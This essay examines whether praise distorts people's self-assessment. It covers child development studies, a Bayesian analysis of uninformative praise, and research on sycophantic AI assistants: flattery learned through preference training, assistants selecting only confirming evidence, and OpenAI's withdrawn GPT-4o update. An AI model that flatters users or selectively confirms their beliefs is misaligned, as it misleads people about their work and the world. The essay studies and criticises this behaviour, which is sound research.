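In a 2017 study, Kim, Lee, Kesebir and Han also examined whether parents' praise works best when it is accurate. According to Entrepreneur, the researchers surveyed about 300 South Korean children and their parents. They screened the children for symptoms of depression and asked how often their parents praised them too much or too little for homework, test scores and grades. Corpus and Good report that children who thought the praise overstated or understated their performance were more depressed and did worse at school.

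In *How Perceptions of the Accuracy of Parental Praise and Criticism Link With Child Adjustment*, Xing and Yao studied 1,230 children, aged 11 on average, in Chinese county towns. The children typically thought their parents slightly overpraised and slightly overcriticised them. Those who saw the praise as inflated or deflated had more adjustment problems, and perfectionism accounted for part of the link in some cases.

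These findings may give parents good reason to praise what their children have actually achieved, but they are a poor guide to whether praise distorts self-assessment, because both surveys rely on the child's perception of accuracy. Suppose a mother calls her daughter's 4-out-of-10 essay brilliant. If the daughter knows the essay is weak, she will report that her mother overpraises her, and her self-assessment will be fine. If she believes her mother, she will report that the praise is accurate, and the survey will count her as accurately praised even though the praise has misled her. Lee and colleagues also asked parents similar questions, but a parent who sincerely admires a weak essay would also report that the praise is accurate.

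The link with depression may also run the other way. A depressed child may find it hard to believe any compliment, and parents may praise more warmly when a child is struggling at school. Still, these surveys suggest that inflated praise may harm children even when they recognize it as inflated.

### Praise and children's opinions of themselves

A few studies asked children directly how able they thought they were. Henderlong and Lepper cite a 1982 study in which primary school children who received more praise had a higher opinion of their ability. We would expect this if praise were accurate, since able children would earn more of it. The correlation is worrying only if teachers praise children without much regard to their work.

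Unconditional or inflated praise does distort self-assessment to some extent. The education researcher Jere Brophy concluded in 1981 that teachers' praise in typical classrooms is often unconditional. Teachers often gave it because a pupil had sought it, and it did not correlate with achievement. Corpus and Good describe a tendency to give minority students globally positive feedback, which may deprive them of information about what good work requires. If children judge their ability partly by praise that is unrelated to achievement, some of them will misjudge it, though this is an inference from separate studies.

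A 1974 study that Henderlong and Lepper also cite bears indirectly on resolution. Pupils in classrooms with more praise gave up on tasks sooner, looked at the teacher more often to check, and gave answers that sounded like questions. They seem to have been waiting for the teacher to tell them whether they were right. Children who rely on the teacher in this way may get little practice at telling good answers from bad ones. But teachers may also give more praise to classes that already seem unsure of themselves.

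Praise for one subject might also distort a student's view of another. A student who is often praised for her writing but never for her maths could decide that she is bad at maths, even if she is about equally good at both. *Are Students' Math and Verbal Motivational Beliefs Malleable?* reports an experiment on this. Praise had positive effects only for verbal work, where it raised how much some students valued the subject for its own sake. It did not produce the expected drop in beliefs about the other subject, so at least in this experiment, uneven praise did not easily distort students' views of their relative strengths.

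### Who receives inflated praise

Parents seem to inflate their praise more often for children with low self-esteem. Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014), in *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, asked 712 adults, most of them Dutch parents, to write down what they would say to six imaginary children who had made a drawing, solved a maths problem or played the piano. When the child's description suggested low self-esteem, 33% of the praise was inflated, compared with 18% when it suggested high self-esteem.

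The researchers then filmed 114 parents at home as they gave their own child, aged 7 to 11, twelve arithmetic problems. The parents praised the child about six times in roughly five minutes, and a quarter of that praise was inflated, such as "Super good!" or "Fantastic!" Children with lower self-esteem again received more inflated praise. How often a parent gave it was unrelated to how many problems the child got right, so this praise looks unconditional as well as inflated. But the average child solved eleven of the twelve problems, so there was little difference in performance for the praise to reflect. Some of the inflated praise may also have been deserved, because the researchers classed praise as inflated if it contained a word like "incredibly" or "perfect", without judging whether the child had earned it.

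Three years later, Brummelman and other colleagues published *When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates* (2017), which followed 120 Dutch children aged 7 to 11 to test two predictions. Children who absorb inflated praise should become narcissistic, with an exaggerated sense of their own importance, while those who treat it as a standard they must keep meeting should eventually have lower self-esteem. Inflated praise predicted lower self-esteem. It also predicted more narcissism, but only among children whose self-esteem was already high. Ordinary praise predicted neither outcome.

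Overpraise more often went with lower self-esteem in this study, although people who worry about it usually expect it to give children too high an opinion of themselves. It is hard to say how much of this the praise caused. Brummelman, Crocker and Bushman (2016) describe praise and self-worth as influencing each other, so that a child's low self-esteem draws inflated praise from adults, which may then lower it further. Following children over time helps to separate the two directions but can't rule out other differences between families. The study also measured self-esteem rather than the accuracy of children's self-assessments, so it can't show whether a child who comes to think less of herself is moving towards a fair view of her arithmetic or away from one.

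### Avoiding the next test

Praise can also affect self-assessment by changing whether people want to find out how good they are. The classic experiment is reported in *Drug choice as a self-handicapping strategy in response to noncontingent success* (Berglas and Jones, 1978). College students worked on a set of problems, and the experimenters told all of them that they had succeeded. Some had solvable problems and could see how they had earned the result. Others had insoluble problems, so they had been guessing, and their success must have seemed like luck. All the students expected a second test on similar problems, and before it they could choose between a drug that supposedly improved performance and one that supposedly impaired it.

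Only the men who had succeeded by luck preferred the drug that would make them do worse. Berglas and Jones called this self-handicapping, which means setting up an obstacle in advance so that you can blame it if you fail. If these men failed the second test, they could blame the drug. A second experiment found the same preference among men, but only when they had been told they succeeded. The women did not show this preference, a difference the theory had not predicted.

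The experiment did not ask the students to estimate their ability, so it measured neither bias nor resolution. The men's choice suggests that the false success had not made them overconfident, since people who believe they can solve the next set of problems have no reason to want an excuse. If anything, they seem to have judged their chances quite well, but the unearned success gave them a reputation to protect. Taking the drug would also have deprived them of information that could have settled their doubts about their ability, because a man who did badly under its influence would not know whether he could have done better without it.

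Brummelman and colleagues found a milder form of avoidance in their third study. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 240 children aged 8 to 12 copied Van Gogh's *Wild Roses*. Each child then received a note from a fictitious professional painter. A third of the notes included the sentence "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing!", a third left out the word "incredibly", and the rest did not evaluate the drawing. Each child then chose four more pictures to copy, each time from a pair with one easy and one difficult version. The experimenter explained that the children would make more mistakes on the difficult ones but learn more from them.

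On average, the praise made no difference to how many difficult pictures the children chose. But compared with "beautiful", "incredibly beautiful" led children with low self-esteem to choose fewer difficult pictures and children with high self-esteem to choose more. The difference was reliable only for children whose self-esteem was at least 1.3 standard deviations below average or at least 0.5 above it. If self-esteem followed a bell curve, that would mean harm for roughly the lowest tenth of children and a benefit for roughly the top three-tenths. The evidence for the two underlying trends was also modest, with p-values just under .04.

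The researchers measured motivation. They did not ask the children how good they thought their drawings were, or compare the praise with the quality of the drawings. They asked how sincere the note seemed, and the children found "incredibly beautiful" just as sincere as "beautiful", even if they had low self-esteem. The children also did not take the praise as a sign that the painter thought they had little ability. So those who avoided the difficult pictures had apparently believed the compliment was sincere. Brummelman and colleagues think that these children took it as a standard and were afraid of falling short next time.

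So we can't safely assume that people will discount praise just because it is extravagant. A child who believes the note and then copies only easy pictures will get little evidence of what she can do. Her self-assessment might become less accurate after months of such choices, but observing children for one afternoon in a museum can't show whether it would.

### The self-esteem emails that backfired

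The best-known experiment against the self-esteem movement has the least to do with self-assessment. Forsyth and colleagues, including Baumeister, wanted and expected to help students who had scored below 80% on the first exam in a large psychology course. Ninety students agreed to take part, and 86 finished. Each student received a weekly email with a review question for six weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the email also urged them to keep their self-esteem high. The first message told them that students with high self-esteem get better grades, and ended "Hold your head—and your self-esteem—high." A second group also received messages about taking responsibility for their grades, and a third received only the question.

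Among students who had earned a D or an F on the first exam, the average score of those who received the self-esteem messages fell from 57% to 38% on the final. The scores of the D and F students in the other two groups did not change. Forsyth and colleagues suggest that weak students learned from the messages to feel good about themselves whatever their results, and that the easiest way to do this was to care less about the course and study less.

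A fall of 19 points is large, but only 45 of the students had a D or an F, about fifteen in each group, so a few who stopped studying could have lowered the average a lot. The difference between the groups was right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = .05). The responsibility messages also failed to help, although similar messages had raised failing students' grades in a 1987 study by Forsyth and two other colleagues. Two small experiments with such different results are a reason not to rely heavily on either. Forsyth and colleagues doubted that anyone could ethically repeat the later experiment after seeing the possible harm.

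The messages were also closer to encouragement than to ordinary praise, since they did not say that a student's work was good. They included a claim about self-esteem and grades that Baumeister's own review would soon call into question. It is unclear whether they raised self-esteem. When asked how good they felt about themselves on a five-point scale, students who had received the messages averaged 4.3, compared with 3.9 for those who had received only review questions, but the difference was not reliable.

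The main result is therefore about grades. The students already knew their first exam score, and they could have kept an accurate view of their chances but lost interest in the course, or they could have come to believe that they were doing fine. The last email asked whether they felt good about themselves as psychology students. Of those in the self-esteem group who replied, 70% gave the highest possible rating on the self-esteem questions, though none of them had scored above a C on the first exam. But a student can feel good about herself and still expect to fail. If the email had also asked what score they expected on the final, the researchers could have compared the answers with the results to see whether the messages had made anyone overconfident.

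## When should praise change what people think of their own work?

Praise can distort self-assessment only if there is a right amount for it to change someone's opinion of their work. Bayes's rule, a theorem about probability, gives a way to work out that amount for a compliment, as for any other evidence. Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. For example, a cough is poor evidence of pneumonia if many people without pneumonia are also coughing.

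### A habitual praiser and a strict one

Suppose a writer wants to know whether she is good enough for a certain magazine and thinks there is a 50% chance that she is. She shows a story to an AI assistant that praises 95% of writers who meet the magazine's standard and 85% of those who do not. (These figures are invented.) The assistant praises her story.

Of 200 writers in her position, half would meet the standard. The assistant would praise 95 of the 100 who meet it and 85 of the 100 who don't, so 180 writers would receive praise. Only 95 of those 180, about 53%, would meet the standard, so the praise should raise her estimate by about three points, from 50% to 53%.

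In symbols, let M mean that she meets the standard, and let P(M | praise) be the probability of M given that she received praise. Then:

P(M | praise) = P(praise | M) × P(M) ÷ [P(praise | M) × P(M) + P(praise | not M) × P(not M)]

= (0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53

The same rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after praise = odds before praise × P(praise | M) ÷ P(praise | not M)

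The final fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is. For the assistant it is 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12, and a ratio of 1 would mean that its praise is no evidence. Suppose a strict teacher praises 80% of writers who meet the standard and 20% of those who do not. Her ratio is 4, so one compliment from her should take a writer from even odds to 4 to 1, an 80% chance that the work meets the standard.

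Each further compliment multiplies the odds again. It would take twelve or thirteen compliments from the assistant to match one from the teacher. Even that assumes each compliment is an independent judgement, for instance of a different story. If the writer pastes in the same story three times, she learns very little from the second and third compliments.

| What the writer receives | Her estimate if she knows the assistant's habits | Her estimate if she reads it as a strict teacher's reply |
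|---|---|---|
| One compliment | 53% | 80% |
| Three independent compliments | 58% | 98% |
| One reply without praise | 25% | 20% |

In the last row, the assistant withholds praise from only 20 of the 200 writers, and 15 of them fall short of the standard, so a reply without praise should lower her estimate to 25%. When an assistant praises most people, the absence of praise is much stronger evidence than praise. It is also rare, and she would never get that evidence if the assistant praised everyone.

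Unconditional praise misleads only people who take it to be conditional. If all 200 writers read the assistant's replies as if they came from a strict teacher, their estimates will average 74%, although only half of them meet the standard. If they all know the assistant's habits, their estimates will still average 50%, which is unbiased.

Writers who discount the assistant's praise avoid the bias, but their resolution is still poor. If they guess that they meet the standard when the assistant praises them and that they don't when it stays silent, they will be right 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. With the strict teacher, they would be right 80% of the time.

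### Can people tell which praiser they have?

Young children can tell selective praise from indiscriminate praise if they see enough of both. In *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018) showed people videos of two teachers looking at a child's tracings of shapes, three good and three bad. One teacher said "Wow, that's great!" about all six, while the other said it only about the good ones and called the rest "okay". Each teacher then praised a different new tracing, and participants chose the better of the two without seeing them. Of 86 adults, 87% chose the tracing that the selective teacher had praised. So did 72.5% of 40 children aged four and five, who were choosing between their own tracings.

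In a third experiment, both teachers praised three tracings out of six, but one praised the good ones and the other praised the bad ones. About 74% of four-year-olds trusted the teacher whose praise had matched the quality of the work, so the children were not simply favouring whoever praised less.

These participants could see good and bad tracings side by side and hear what each teacher said about them, whereas the writer sees only her own stories and the replies to them. She could submit something she knows is bad and see what reply it gets, but most people probably don't think of this.

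People seem to lean towards the flattering answer when they have to work out from their own results whether feedback depends on their performance. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill* (Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), people hit cartoon moles on a touchscreen and received positive or negative feedback, which depended on their accuracy in some stretches and was random in others. After each hit, they said whether they thought the feedback was random or based on their accuracy. The 51 people in the main analysis were more likely to say that feedback reflected their skill when it was positive, so during the random stretches they were wrong more often after positive feedback than after negative. This is the same mistake as taking unconditional praise for conditional praise. But the random feedback was positive only half the time, and people might more easily notice that praise is unconditional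 when an assistant is positive nearly always.

People who know a signal is weak may still make too much of it. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people change their minds too much in response to weak evidence and too little in response to strong evidence. The pattern held in laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets. An economics working paper, *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, suggests this happens because people start with an idea, based on experience, of how strong evidence usually is and adjust it only partly to the case in front of them. If this applies to praise, which neither paper studied, a writer used to demanding teachers could move well past 53% even though she knows the assistant praises easily.

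### When a compliment lowers the estimate

A writer can infer from a compliment what the praiser expected of her, as well as whether she meets the standard. Wulf-Uwe Meyer found that adults praised for a routine success thought they had done badly on an earlier test. The usual explanation is that they took the praise as evidence that the praiser expected little of them.

*The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame* (Kaspar and Stelz, 2013) reviews the research that followed Meyer's first experiments in the 1970s. In the standard scenario, two students pass an easy test and the teacher praises only one of them. Both then fail a difficult test, and the teacher blames only the student who wasn't praised. Many people who read this conclude that the teacher thinks the blamed student is more able.

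Meyer's account assumes people believe that teachers praise effort and that a student who needs more effort to get the same result has less ability. The psychologist Manfred Hofer doubted that effort was a necessary part of the explanation. When he told people that both students had tried equally hard, they still drew the same conclusion about ability. He proposed instead that people take blame as a sign that a result was worse than the teacher expected, which would make praise a sign that it was better than expected.

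Praise can give someone good reason to raise or lower their estimate of their own ability. If an editor who knows a writer's work congratulates her on her spelling, the writer may reasonably suspect that the editor expects little from her. If she respects the editor's judgement, she should then lower her own estimate.

It is unclear how often people reason like this. Kaspar and Stelz cite an analysis in which an average of 64% of participants showed the effect, with large differences between studies. In their own study of 141 Germans aged 11 to 96, only 43% thought the teacher rated the blamed student as more able, while 47% thought the opposite. Many in the second group attributed the teacher's behaviour to favouritism. Participants were also judging what an imaginary teacher thought of two strangers, rather than judging themselves.

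Kaspar and Stelz describe a 1981 study that bears more directly on self-assessment. Over twelve lessons, students whose teachers did not praise their answers to memory questions came to think better of their own memory, while students whose answers were praised did not.

The effect seems to depend on the praiser knowing how able the person is and being known to judge people against one another rather than against their own earlier work. A writer has little reason to feel patronised by an assistant that is equally warm to everyone and has never seen her work before.

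### Good news and bad news about oneself

Another way to depart from Bayes's rule is to give flattering evidence more weight than unflattering evidence. Möbius and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, report that people do this with feedback on their own ability and also change their minds too little overall, a tendency economists call conservatism. Both biases were much weaker when the feedback had nothing to do with the participants.

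Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018), in *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait*, used a similar method with 297 students in Denmark. The students took three short tests of reasoning, language and arithmetic. After each test, they estimated the chance that they had scored in the top half of a group of eight. A computer then showed them six balls, one at a time, and they gave a new estimate after each. Every ball was black or red, with a 70% chance of being black if the student was in the top half and a 30% chance if not.

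Someone who starts at 50% and sees a black ball should move to 70%. Among students who never changed their estimate in the wrong direction, the typical response was equivalent to moving to about 58%, and they reacted just as weakly to red balls. In the full data, good news (a black ball) carried more weight than bad news (a red ball) because about 10% of all changes were in the wrong direction, and these mistakes were roughly twice as common after a red ball.

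The feedback still helped. Students' average estimate hardly changed, from 54% to 55%, but by the sixth ball their estimates matched their actual rank more closely. So a run of noisy signals improved resolution without adding much bias, because the signals depended on performance.

Other researchers have also had trouble finding a tendency to give more weight to good news. Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, found the same pattern of updating whether the information concerned the participants, their money or nothing they cared about, which makes it harder to attribute the pattern to vanity. According to Buser and colleagues, an earlier version of his study found a tendency to give more weight to bad news. Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, found no extra weight given to good news about money. Cavalan, de Gardelle and Vergnaud, in *No evidence of biased updating in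 beliefs about absolute performance*, found no evidence of bias when people judged how well they did rather than whether they beat others. Of the judgements studied, this is the closest to the writer's.

Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers often compared different tasks. Drobner and Goerg (2024), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, kept the task the same and changed how much it mattered. After 419 people in Munich took an IQ test, some read an article saying that such tests predict success in life, and others read one saying that the tests do not really measure intelligence. Everyone then received two signals about their result, each with a two-thirds chance of being correct. Those who read that IQ matters gave good news too much weight, and their final estimates were about 5 points higher than the other group's.

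Drobner had found in an earlier study that the bias disappears when people expect to learn the truth straight away, so Drobner and Goerg told participants that they would not learn their true results during the experiment. A writer who expects a magazine's decision tomorrow may therefore judge a compliment more soberly than one who never submits anything.

People do seem to give good news more weight than bad, but only modestly and in some situations. This matters less for habitual praise, which contains hardly any bad news to underweight. How people respond to good news alone is more relevant, and Buser's students responded to it too weakly. But they knew exactly how reliable each ball was, whereas nobody tells the writer how often the assistant praises bad stories.

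### An assistant that chooses the examples

Assistants can also make people overconfident without praising them, by supplying evidence that fits what they already think. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes how this could happen even to someone who follows Bayes's rule.

In their model, a person sees some initial evidence, d₀, and gives each possible hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). She picks a hypothesis, h*, in proportion to these probabilities and tells the assistant about it. An unbiased assistant would ignore h* and take its next example from the world as it is. Given enough such examples, she would settle on the truth, provided it was among the hypotheses she was considering. A sycophantic assistant instead takes its example, d₁, from p(d | h*), the examples she would expect to see if her hypothesis were true. She does not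 know this, so she updates in the usual way:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Batista and Griffiths prove that this update leaves the average probability of each hypothesis at p(h | d₀), where the average is taken over the hypotheses people might pick and the examples they might receive. People as a group therefore learn nothing, but each person who keeps receiving examples that fit h* becomes more certain of it.

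Suppose 100 people see the numbers 2-4-6 and guess the rule behind them. Seventy say "goes up by two" and thirty say "even numbers", which is correct. If the assistant gives everyone examples that fit their guess, all 100 will eventually be sure of their answer, but still only thirty will be right.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people, using a version of Peter Wason's 1960 number puzzle. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence of three numbers, guessed the rule behind it, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Everyone began with 2-4-6, and an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the later sequences. The assistant had one of five sets of instructions. The table shows how many of the 504 people who gave a final guess found the rule under each set.

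| How the assistant behaved | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random: gave sequences of even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming: gave sequences that broke the guessed rule but fitted the real one, such as 2-8-14 for "goes up by two" | 14.1% |
| Agreeable: enthusiastically validated people's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Confirming: gave sequences that fitted both rules, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
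| Default: ran the game, with no instructions about how to choose sequences | 5.9% |

Between the first and third rounds, confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming assistant and by 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming assistant and by 56.8 with random sequences. Among people who never found the rule, confidence still rose by 10.5 points with the confirming assistant and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one.

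These ratings are self-assessments because people were judging whether their own answers were right. The default group used an assistant that had not been told to flatter them. About 94% of the group finished with a wrong answer, but the group had become more confident.

The results for confidence are stronger than those for discovery. The confirming and disconfirming groups did not differ reliably in how often they found the rule (p = .143), and the default group did worse than the disconfirming group by a margin that was only just significant (p = .043, one-sided test). The fivefold gap between the default and random groups has much stronger statistical support, although Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison. About 16% of the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. If those who left were the ones who were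 stuck, the random group's results look better than they should. The experiment had no group without an assistant, so it can't show whether people would have done better alone. The puzzle was abstract, and most people spent only about five minutes on the study.

### Why a selected fact is harder to discount than a compliment

Praising a writer is different from choosing evidence to suit her. The value of "What a wonderful story!" as evidence depends entirely on how often the assistant says such things about bad stories. If the assistant instead explains correctly why her two best paragraphs work but doesn't mention that the ending makes no sense, she can check everything it said and still not find the omission.

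Of the five assistants, the agreeable one came closest to giving unconditional praise, because it was instructed to make people feel intelligent and correct. Its users found the rule about twice as often as users of the default assistant. With roughly a hundred people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that enthusiasm made people worse at finding the rule. The choice of examples may have mattered more than the assistant's warmth.

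It is also not enough to know that an assistant may be choosing its evidence to please. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a perfectly rational user starts out undecided about a factual question. In each of 100 rounds, she gives an opinion and the assistant replies with a piece of evidence. Some replies are impartial, and the rest are whatever would best support the opinion she has just given. The researchers counted how often she became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

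Users who knew that the assistant might flatter them, but had to work out how often, became certain of something false much less often than users who trusted it completely. When between 10% and 50% of the replies were flattering, they still made this error more often than they would have with an impartial assistant. Above 50%, the error became less common because the flattery was easier to notice. Restricting the assistant to true facts helped the trusting users, but the suspicious ones were fooled more often by selected facts than by invented ones. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selection is harder to detect.

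These are simulations, and they concern beliefs about the world rather than about one's own work. But they suggest a complication for the writer. She could discount the assistant's praise correctly only because she knew how freely it gave praise. If she had to infer this from its replies, an assistant that praised nearly everything might mislead her less than one that was only somewhat too generous.

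## Why do assistants encourage before they evaluate?

An assistant that praises almost everyone gives people little information about their work, but companies can end up building one for two reasons. They train assistants partly on people's approval, and people tend to approve of replies that affirm them, so training can produce flattery that nobody intended. Companies also usually choose a warm tone for their assistants, and there is a reasonable case for that choice.

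### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Developers then train it on examples of good replies, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. After that comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually works like this:

1. People read two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices. It gives any reply a score.
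3. The assistant writes replies to many messages, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

Suppose raters compare two replies to the student's weak essay about school hours. One opens with "This is a strong argument" and then suggests mentioning working parents. The other starts with the suggestion. If raters choose the first reply slightly more often, the preference model will learn to score it slightly higher, and training can magnify that difference. An assistant that always gave the higher-scoring reply would open with praise every time, even if only 56% of raters had preferred it. In practice the result is less extreme, because developers usually limit how far this training can change the model and other features of a reply also affect its score. This can happen without anyone deciding that the assistant should flatter people, and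 the raters never find out what mark the essay got.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave an early demonstration that assistants tailor their feedback to the user. They asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems, then asked again with an added remark such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the argument". The assistants were often more positive about the same text if the user claimed to have written it or to like it, and more negative if the user disliked it. The researchers compared each assistant's feedback only with its comment without the remark, so the results don't show whether that initial comment was already too kind.

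To find out whether human preferences could be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from data that Anthropic had collected for training assistants. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model then used these features to predict which reply the rater had chosen:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

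Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is a weight showing how much raters favour that feature, and σ turns the total into a probability, with a total of 0 giving 50%. A single feature could change the probability by up to about 6 percentage points, so the largest weights were around 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful replies, but a reply to someone who is mistaken can't be truthful and also agree with them.

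This analysis measured agreement rather than praise, but the result probably extends to praise in many cases, because complimenting a student who is proud of her essay also means agreeing with her.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote messages in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions, and compared possible replies. The preference model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. So honest feedback can score higher than flattery if it is useful enough. However, these raters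 were reading replies to somebody else's mistake, and people may find a correction less appealing when they are rating feedback on their own work.

Preference training cannot be the only cause, because the researchers found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. Earlier stages of training probably contributed. During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to the user. When the researchers instead used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two other forms of sycophancy decreased.

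*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) presents a more limited version of the explanation. It analyzes three human preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the difference varied in size between datasets, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate, as when a teacher praises a strong argument. Raters' choices could still teach an assistant to flatter if the preference model can't distinguish a strong essay from a weak one, because the model might learn only that raters tend to prefer affirming replies.

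Ordinary users also seem to like affirmation. *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That's Bad for Students* (Sparks, 2026) describes Stanford experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with chatbots or evaluated the chatbots' advice. Participants tended to judge the sycophantic chatbots more trustworthy and helpful, whatever their own background or general attitude to AI. A company that asks its users which version of an assistant they prefer may therefore choose the more flattering one.

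### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. The company finished the release on a Friday and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

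OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with a ChatGPT update. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made other changes, including to how the model used memories of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

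Users' approval then influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its other tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, which it later described as the wrong call. The user test was unlikely to catch an error caused by training on users' approval, because both relied on whether people liked the replies.

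In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". A student who presses thumbs-up is recording how she feels when she reads that her essay is strong. She may feel differently when she gets 4 out of 10 a week later, but she is unlikely to go back and change her rating. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which could help, provided that users who are later disappointed connect this with the earlier compliment.

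This account is unusually informative because it comes from the company that trained the model, but it isn't an experiment. OpenAI called it an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. It did not report a test in which it removed only the thumbs-up data. Written instructions may also have contributed. In a blog post about the withdrawal, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed to a line in the system prompt that instructed the model to "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI also acknowledged that qualities it had deliberately aimed for, such as being supportive, can have unintended side effects.

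### What the makers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In February 2025, OpenAI asked for a default style that was "warm, empathetic, and helpful" (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) also asked the assistant to help users without flattering them or always agreeing with them. When people want a critique of their work, the assistant should give constructive feedback and behave like a firm sounding board rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

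The document also ruled out white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. OpenAI rejects the reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" because the model would be lying to make the user less anxious. That reply is more encouragement than praise, but it makes a prediction the assistant has no grounds for.

Another example concerns a haiku about eating McDonald's food in a hotel room. The reply OpenAI approves of starts by praising the poem's "unexpected specificity" and its contrasts. It then suggests adding a sensory detail, mentions that the poem doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern, and ends by calling it "unique and evocative". The reply OpenAI rejects is also full of praise, and the only stated objection is that it doesn't mention the syllables. By this standard, an assistant may praise first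 and last as long as it includes the criticism in between.

A poet who got ten such replies to ten haiku might still not know which was best. The section on sycophancy also doesn't distinguish between praising the work and praising the writer, and it doesn't mention research on process praise or growth mindsets.

OpenAI treats overpraise as sycophancy even when it contradicts the user. In a third example, a user says that a definition of the electoral college seems "kind of bad", and OpenAI labels the reply "I think it's a great definition! I wouldn't change a thing" as sycophantic. The rules against sycophancy and lying are both defaults that a user or developer can override with explicit instructions, so a company building an app on OpenAI's models could still ask for unconditional encouragement.

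OpenAI rewrote the document a year later, announcing in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that it had reorganised its guidance around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), these include honesty and care, and care involves attending to people's circumstances and doing work they can rely on. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company dropped most of its style rules.

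In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He regrets that OpenAI cut language about kindness and loving humanity, which he thinks it mistook for matters of style. He also quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" will fail to use its abilities where people most need them. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o failure in similar terms. It therefore still seems to want its models to avoid flattery, but it gives fewer detailed instructions about tone.

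Companies have also disagreed about particular phrases. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it was too formal. It gave "Good question" as an example of the new touches, which it described as genuine and not flattery. Three months earlier, Anthropic had instructed Claude 4, in its published system prompt, not to begin by calling a question good, great or fascinating. People can learn from the phrase only if the assistant saves it for good questions. In its constitution for Claude, a long public description of the character it wants the model to have, Anthropic also asks for tact without dishonesty. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules.

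Products for students add their own instructions. ChatGPT's study mode and Claude's learning mode, both launched in 2025, guide students with questions instead of simply giving them answers. Google's principles for LearnLM, a family of models it adapted for teaching, include stimulating curiosity and helping learners monitor their own understanding. An AI tutor following the second principle might ask a student to rate her essay before it comments. Sparks notes that other tutoring products, such as Khanmigo and MagicSchool, rely on general-purpose models. Their makers therefore start with the tendencies those models acquired in training.

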